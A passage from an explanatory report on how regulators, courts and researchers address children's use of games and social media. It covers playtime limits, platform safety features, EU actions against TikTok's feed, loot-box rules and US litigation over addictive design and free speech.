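China has tried much stricter limits. From November 2019, companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10pm and 8am. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, examined 7 billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before the limits took effect and the 11 weeks after. The records came from games that use game-development software from Unity.

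The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of accounts played heavily before the limits and 0.88% afterwards. This increase was far below the doubling they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful change, and several countries without limits saw larger increases, so they don't conclude that the limits backfired. In September 2021 China restricted minors to playing between 8pm and 9pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Heavy play again rose slightly, from 0.44% to 0.59% of accounts.

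This is weaker evidence about children than it looks, because the records don't include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors held the same share of the accounts in the study and were as likely as adults to play heavily, stopping all heavy play by minors would have reduced the overall rate only from 0.77% to 0.72%, a smaller change than its normal variation from week to week. The 6.4% figure dates from after the first limits, so the earlier share may have been higher, but the study could still have missed a large effect on minors.

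Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children could borrow an adult's account, and many of the games came from small companies that may not have checked anyone's age. Large companies such as Tencent said they complied, so heavy players may have moved to smaller games. For a decade, South Korea banned under-16s from playing online games after midnight, and a study based on players' own reports suggested this didn't reduce playing time either. Time limits probably can't work well without reliable age checks.

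### Do the platforms' settings work?

In 2026 researchers tested 86 safety features for young users on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They came from New York University and Northeastern University, according to Begeek's *Sécurité des ados sur les réseaux, l’étude qui fait mal aux géants* (2026). A feature passed only if it worked and a child could easily find it. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, reports that 51 failed. The researchers couldn't get nine to work at all, 34 gave too little protection, and eight were too hard to find in the settings. On each platform, more than half of the features failed, and the tools against bullying and compulsive use did worst.

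The platforms dispute several of the findings, and the researchers didn't test the controls in parents' accounts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that safety features work as the platforms describe. *Most social media child safety features fail* (2026) also covers an Australian study, which found that platforms were failing at the first step of checking ages under the country's ban on accounts for under-16s.

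A feature that passes such a test may still not help. YouTube says its reminders have helped users manage their screen time but gives no figures. The best comparison is probably Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where daily limits reduced adults' phone use. But most of them could not immediately override their limits, whereas a teenager can dismiss a reminder in a second. A platform could easily test how much this difference matters by randomly giving teenagers either a reminder or a limit that they can change only for the next day, then comparing their sleep and viewing.

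### What strict limits take away

Children also learn, make things and meet friends on these platforms, and the Commission says protections must not restrict their rights more than necessary. It wants platforms to consider less drastic measures before setting age limits, and to close off a risky section rather than the whole service.

Broad rules can take away things that are good for children, as Roblox's catalogue shows. Its ban on free-form drawing is presumably aimed at obscene pictures, but it also takes a creative hobby away from a 15-year-old. The ban on social hangouts may protect her from adults who want to harm her, but may also take away the place where she meets her friends. A ban on sensitive issues could exclude a thoughtful game about bullying or war. Monitoring can also do harm. Instagram now alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide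 or self-harm. This could save a life, but a teenager who is afraid of her parents may stop searching for help.

A platform can avoid much of this conflict by being stricter about what it recommends than about what children can look for. YouTube's limits on repetition work this way, spreading the videos out without removing them. A platform could likewise keep a game with a daily chance-based item off children's home pages but let a child join a friend who is already playing it, with the item switched off. Roblox has a cruder version, in which a parent with a linked account can approve individual games outside the child's catalogue. A nine-year-old whose friends all play such a game can then join them without getting the rest of the older catalogue.

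## Laws and court cases

The European guidelines on minors are voluntary, but the Digital Services Act is binding. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks its service creates, including risks to children, public health, elections and mental well-being, and how its recommender contributes to them. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The platform chooses these measures itself, since neither article prescribes a ranking formula. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if the measures fall short.

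### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to addictive design, including infinite scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok called these findings false and said it would contest them. In July the Commission objected to how TikTok protects minors' accounts.

The third set, from 6 November, is about the For You feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believed this was the first time any regulator had challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok did not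 immediately respond to Martin's request for comment.

None of these findings is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and challenge it before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that seeing hundreds of such videos in a row is harmful, even if a single one may not be. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents from TikTok. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed do not work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

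The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also keeps outsiders from checking the results. The details of a test probably matter a lot, since results varied widely by topic in Pecher and colleagues' audit of TikTok.

The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. That should help a girl who lingers on dieting videos because they upset her. It would help less for a lonely boy who asks for more videos about loneliness, so TikTok would probably also need to limit repetition.

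### What TikTok's risk report measured

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company then assessed that risk.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means it tries not to recommend a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok allows. It rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. For the tools that users control, the report says how many people use them, but not whether those people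 see less repetition as a result.

A more useful figure would be the number of teenagers who saw, say, more than 50 videos about sadness in a week, with and without dispersion. Removing 10,000 more videos that broke TikTok's rules might not change that number. TikTok also gives a single rating to a broad category that includes dangerous challenges and extended use, so readers can't tell how much of the risk it attributes to the recommender.

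Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had left a control group of about 10% of users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him, but it does reveal a danger in long holdout experiments like those *Better Feeds* recommends, because people in the control group go without the protection. A company should stop such a test once it has good evidence that a safeguard works, and should probably not run one on children at all when the possible harm is this serious.

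### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would limit children's ability to open accounts on risky social networks and video platforms, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, sets out the age limits:

| Age | Access to social networks and video platforms |
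|---|---|
| Under 13 | No social media account; limited access to children's video services through a parent's account, for at most an hour a day, with recommendations and search turned off |
| 13 and 14 | An account only if a parent sets it up, with at most an hour of use a day |
| 15 and over | The user can open an account |

Parents could shorten the hour but not extend it. Platforms would have six months to identify account holders under 15, and would then have to deactivate any account whose owner's age they couldn't establish.

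The account limit applies to services with risky features, such as profiling-based recommendations. Dreyer points out that every large platform has at least one of these features. But the limit doesn't apply to online games, so a nine-year-old could keep an account on a game platform.

Games, game platforms and app stores would instead have to follow the Act's design rules. According to Dreyer, these rules cover features including recommenders, default settings, contact features, notifications and rewards. Companies outside the EU would have to comply if people in the EU can use their services. The design rules could affect the racing game with the daily item more than the age limit would, since the game relies on rewards and notifications to bring players back.

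Martin reports that the Act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" may leave a large loophole. In the earlier example, game B scored 22 points on minutes and revenue, and game A scored 20.6. If the platform added 0.01 times a child's own rating of each game, from 1 to 5, it would no longer rely solely on engagement. But the ratings could change the gap by at most 0.04 points, so the platform would still rank B first. Regulators would have to examine the weights, or check how the rankings change when the engagement terms are removed.

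A European Parliament committee asked in 2025 for bans on engagement-based recommenders for minors and on loot boxes in games accessible to children, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). That November, the full Parliament passed a resolution on protecting minors by 483 votes to 82 (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025), but the resolution isn't law.

According to Steininger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, Germany's games industry association and the USK, which oversees age ratings for games there, have warned that the Act could weaken the protection of minors. The daily limit also needs evidence. A study of China's limits on playing time found no measurable reduction in heavy play, but it couldn't identify which players were children, and the Commission's limit comes with stricter age checks.

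### Loot boxes and the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, is a consumer law. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to any trader that targets EU consumers, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, explains. A small game studio would therefore have to comply as well as a large platform. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, describes what would change for players:

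| Feature | Adults | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes | The game shows the odds and lets players turn them off | Banned |
| Paying to win or to progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Paid virtual currency | The game shows what items cost in real money | Also off until a parent approves |

According to Petrov, the stricter rules cover games aimed at children, and also protect players of other games when the company is reasonably sure they are minors.

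A game might have to ignore bulk discounts on currency when it works out an item's real price. In the earlier example, 400 tokens cost $5, 1,000 cost $10 and a hat costs 450 tokens. At the undiscounted rate, the game would have to show the hat's price as about $5.63 instead of $4.50. This is more honest, but the child still has to spend $10 to get the hat, because the smaller pack has too few tokens. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer group BEUC had asked for a complete ban on paid currencies, which would have solved this problem.

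Users could also turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as streaks and unprompted notifications (Petrov) or autoplay and infinite scrolling (Isola). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes parts of the Act but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The phone experiment gives some support to this criticism, because Allcott and colleagues expected their time limits to have less effect without the researchers' guidance.

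The text of the EU Digital Fairness Act clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A recommender design that manipulates a user into watching for another hour could therefore break consumer law even if she spends nothing.

The loot box and currency rules would affect a platform's ranking even though they don't cover what counts toward the ranking score. If a game is no longer allowed to sell children a daily chance-based item, a recommender that ranks games higher when players spend more can't promote the game for those sales.

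The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. That is about €30 per EU resident. The estimate covers everything from subscriptions to advertising, so it gives little indication of how much children would gain from the rules on games.

### The games industry's objections

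Two European trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation (EGDF), called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They said it would leave players with fewer games and undermine age ratings, parental controls and spending tools that already work, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). In Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026), the head of King, the maker of Candy Crush, warned of "dramatic consequences" for more than 1,000 European mobile studios. Before the proposal came out, EGDF's *Commission’s Consumer Protection Plans Threaten the Games Industry* argued that virtual currencies are central to free-to-play mobile games.

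The most specific complaint concerns PEGI, Europe's age-rating system for games. The industry reads the draft as treating every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at children. Petrov notes that since June 2026 PEGI has rated games with paid random items at least 16. Under the industry's reading, a football game rated 16 because it sells card packs would have to get an 18 rating or stop selling the packs, even to adults. A 16 rating means that a game is suitable for 16-year-olds, whether or not its maker is trying to attract them.

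The draft may be less rigid than this. Petrov describes ratings as one kind of evidence about a game's audience, alongside account data and marketing. A leaked version also treated minors as a significant part of the audience if they made up at least 25% of it, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026). Parliament could give the rating less weight and the actual audience more. That would help a studio whose players are nearly all adults, but not Roblox, where 73% of the users who had completed an age check were under 18.

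The industry also objects that terms such as "pay-to-progress" are vague. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) warns that even studios without aggressive sales methods would have to pay for legal reviews, though it concedes that a few operators invited regulation by exploiting players. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force. It also describes a companion regulation that would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

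These are good reasons to define the terms better and give small studios more time. The claim that existing protections work is weaker, since platforms publish little about how many parents use the controls. The German association complains that a 17-year-old would face the same bans as a six-year-old. This is somewhat persuasive for virtual currencies but less so for loot boxes, because the evidence linking loot boxes to later gambling is more consistent for adolescents than for adults.

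### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. A court upheld the verdict in June. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. A failure-to-warn claim depends partly on what a company knew, which audits of a feed can't establish. Lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, so a trial can help show whether a company misread its data or knowingly accepted the harm.

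A jury in New Mexico also found against Meta in 2026. The state mainly accused the company of exposing children to sexual exploitation and misleading the public about how safe its apps were, so the verdict is poor evidence about compulsive use, even though news reports often mention the two verdicts together. Proceedings on what Meta must pay or change followed the verdict.

### The dispute over the science

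Critics of the Los Angeles verdict argue that research hasn't shown that social media causes mental illness. The WHO recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. Paying people to use their phones less didn't significantly change their anxiety or depression. Like most people with such problems, K.G.M. also had other difficulties in her life that could explain them. Her supporters reply that studies of averages can miss severe harm to a few people, and that the jury heard evidence about one person rather than the average user.

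Both sides can be right, because a court and a scientist are answering different questions. Suppose that out of every 1,000 children, 10 develop a serious problem without a certain feature and 15 develop one with it. The feature harms 5 children in every 1,000, which on a platform with 10 million children comes to 50,000. But if one of the 15 sues, the chance that she would have been fine without the feature is only 5/15, or 33%. On these figures alone, she couldn't show that the feature probably caused her problem. In general, if the feature only ever adds cases,

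chance that the feature caused a given case = 1 − 1/(relative risk)

The probability that a feature caused a particular user's harm exceeds 50% only when the feature more than doubles the risk. González-Cabrera and colleagues found that loot box buyers were 2.28 times as likely to report gambling six months later. That would give a probability of 56%, but only if loot boxes explained the whole difference, which the study doesn't show.

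A plaintiff who says an app harmed her needs evidence about her own life, such as when her problems began and whether they eased when she stopped using it. Under California law, the company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it needn't be the only cause. A jury can reasonably find for one plaintiff even when the research on average users is inconclusive, but a verdict for her doesn't show that most heavy users have been harmed.

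K.G.M.'s case also doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking, because it was about the design of the apps as a whole, including autoplay and infinite scrolling as well as recommendations. A jury can't vary these features one at a time, as an experiment could.

### Epic Games, Genshin Impact and Roblox

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has pursued game companies for misleading children or charging them without proper consent. These cases are simpler because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a child was addicted.

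In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million, made up of a $275 million penalty for violating children's privacy law and $245 million in refunds to players. The FTC said that confusing button layouts had led players to buy things by accident, and that children could run up charges without their parents' consent.

In January 2025 the maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had collected children's data unlawfully and misled players about the odds and true cost of loot box prizes. The company also agreed to let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and not to sell them to players under 16 without a parent's consent. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the sales methods were unlawful. The case was not about how a recommender had brought children to the game.

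Roblox has been sued on two different grounds. Louisiana sued in August 2025 and Texas in November 2025, accusing the company of failing to protect children from sexual predators and misleading parents about safety. In suits that began in 2023, families accuse Roblox and several game makers of designing their products to be addictive.

Evidence for one accusation does little to prove the other. The predator cases depend on who could contact a child, how Roblox checked ages and how it responded to reports. The cases about compulsive play depend on streaks, spending and perhaps the ranking signals. Roblox could block every stranger from messaging a nine-year-old and still fill her home page with games that sell daily chance-based items. A large settlement over predators wouldn't show whether Roblox's recommendations harm children.

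### Is a feed free speech?

A California law passed in 2024 bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, meaning a feed that recommends posts based on information about the user. Minors can still search for posts and see those from accounts they follow. The law also restricts notifications to minors at night and during school hours. From January 2027, companies must take steps to work out which users are minors.

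Technology companies argue that laws limiting recommendations violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The companies argue that these laws therefore limit the platform's speech, and also keep teenagers from lawful posts they would like to read.

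California's defenders reply that the law applies to cooking videos and political ones alike, so it restricts the use of children's data rather than any message. The Supreme Court also left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to content standards. A ranking that only predicts how many minutes users will watch may not express anything.

Most feeds combine the platform's own judgement with automatic responses to user behaviour. Facebook, for example, has ranked posts by predicted comments but also demoted publishers it considered unreliable. This could create an awkward incentive, because a platform that adds its own judgements about quality strengthens its free speech claim, even for the parts of the formula that maximise engagement.

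In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed limits as a whole, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. But it blocked a rule to hide like counts from minors by default. Two months later, Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits against the limits. Judges who look at individual feeds will need details about weights and training that platforms rarely publish.

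Video games have free-speech protection in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. A ban on paid loot boxes would probably be easier to defend, since it would limit how companies charge for a game without restricting its story or images.

### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. If a man follows a false cancer cure he saw in a video, he generally can't sue the platform for hosting the video. Whether he can sue the platform for recommending it is disputed.

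Platforms argue that recommending is part of publishing. A newspaper chooses what goes on its front page, and a service with billions of posts has to put them in some order. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York accepted this argument in a case about Facebook and terrorist posts. Without protection from such lawsuits, platforms might remove anything that could get them sued, including accurate posts about disputed treatments.

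In 2024 another appeals court, in Philadelphia, disagreed. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to her. The court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own speech under *Moody*, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because it covers only other people's speech. Platforms answer that a newspaper's choice of letters to print is its own expression even though readers wrote the letters, and that Congress meant to protect such choices. The Supreme Court had left open whether Section 230 covers recommendations in a 2023 case against Google.

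Plaintiffs can avoid much of this dispute by suing over features that don't depend on what anybody posted. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter the company had made that displayed users' speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. K.G.M.'s lawyers also focused on the design of the apps.

Critics reply that the distinction between design and content is artificial, because infinite scrolling wouldn't hold anyone's attention if the videos were boring. They have a point about feeds, where the harm often depends on both the design and the posts. The distinction works better for daily streaks, which bring children back to protect their progress whatever the game is about. It also works for Robux, the currency used in Roblox games, because Roblox sells it directly even though other people make the games.

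### Why misinformation is harder to regulate

A legislature can ban the sale of loot boxes to children without judging whether any statement is true, but a ban on false health videos would require that judgment. Most false statements are also legal in the United States. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that falsehood alone doesn't remove a statement's constitutional protection. Governments can still punish particular kinds of falsehood, such as fraud, defamation and false advertising.

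The "Dr. Isabela Navarro" channel shows how narrow these exceptions are. If its owner sold honey as a treatment for low testosterone, the FTC could act against the advertising. But a video that makes the same claim and earns its money from YouTube's adverts is probably lawful, because the owner isn't selling viewers anything.

There are good reasons for this protection, since officials can be wrong about medicine and have an interest in calling their critics' claims false. Even a narrow law can fail in court. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Section 230 barred California from requiring large platforms to block or label certain deceptive election videos made with AI.

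EU law lets regulators do more. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to public health and elections, including risks from false but lawful claims. The TikTok case could become a model, because the Commission is objecting to the repetition of lawful videos rather than to any single video. The Commission could ask YouTube how many people see dozens of false cancer cures in a month without asking it to delete any. Someone would still have to decide which cures are false, and critics fear that platforms would demote accurate but unpopular claims to avoid large fines.

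A law could also avoid judging whether posts are true. It might stop platforms from ranking health posts by predicted comments, which Facebook voluntarily stopped doing for political posts in 2021, or require them to give researchers data on who sees which posts. Even disclosure rules can conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement to publish ranking weights or the results of experiments might fare better in court, since a company can report that a reply counts ten times as much as a like without taking a position on vaccines.
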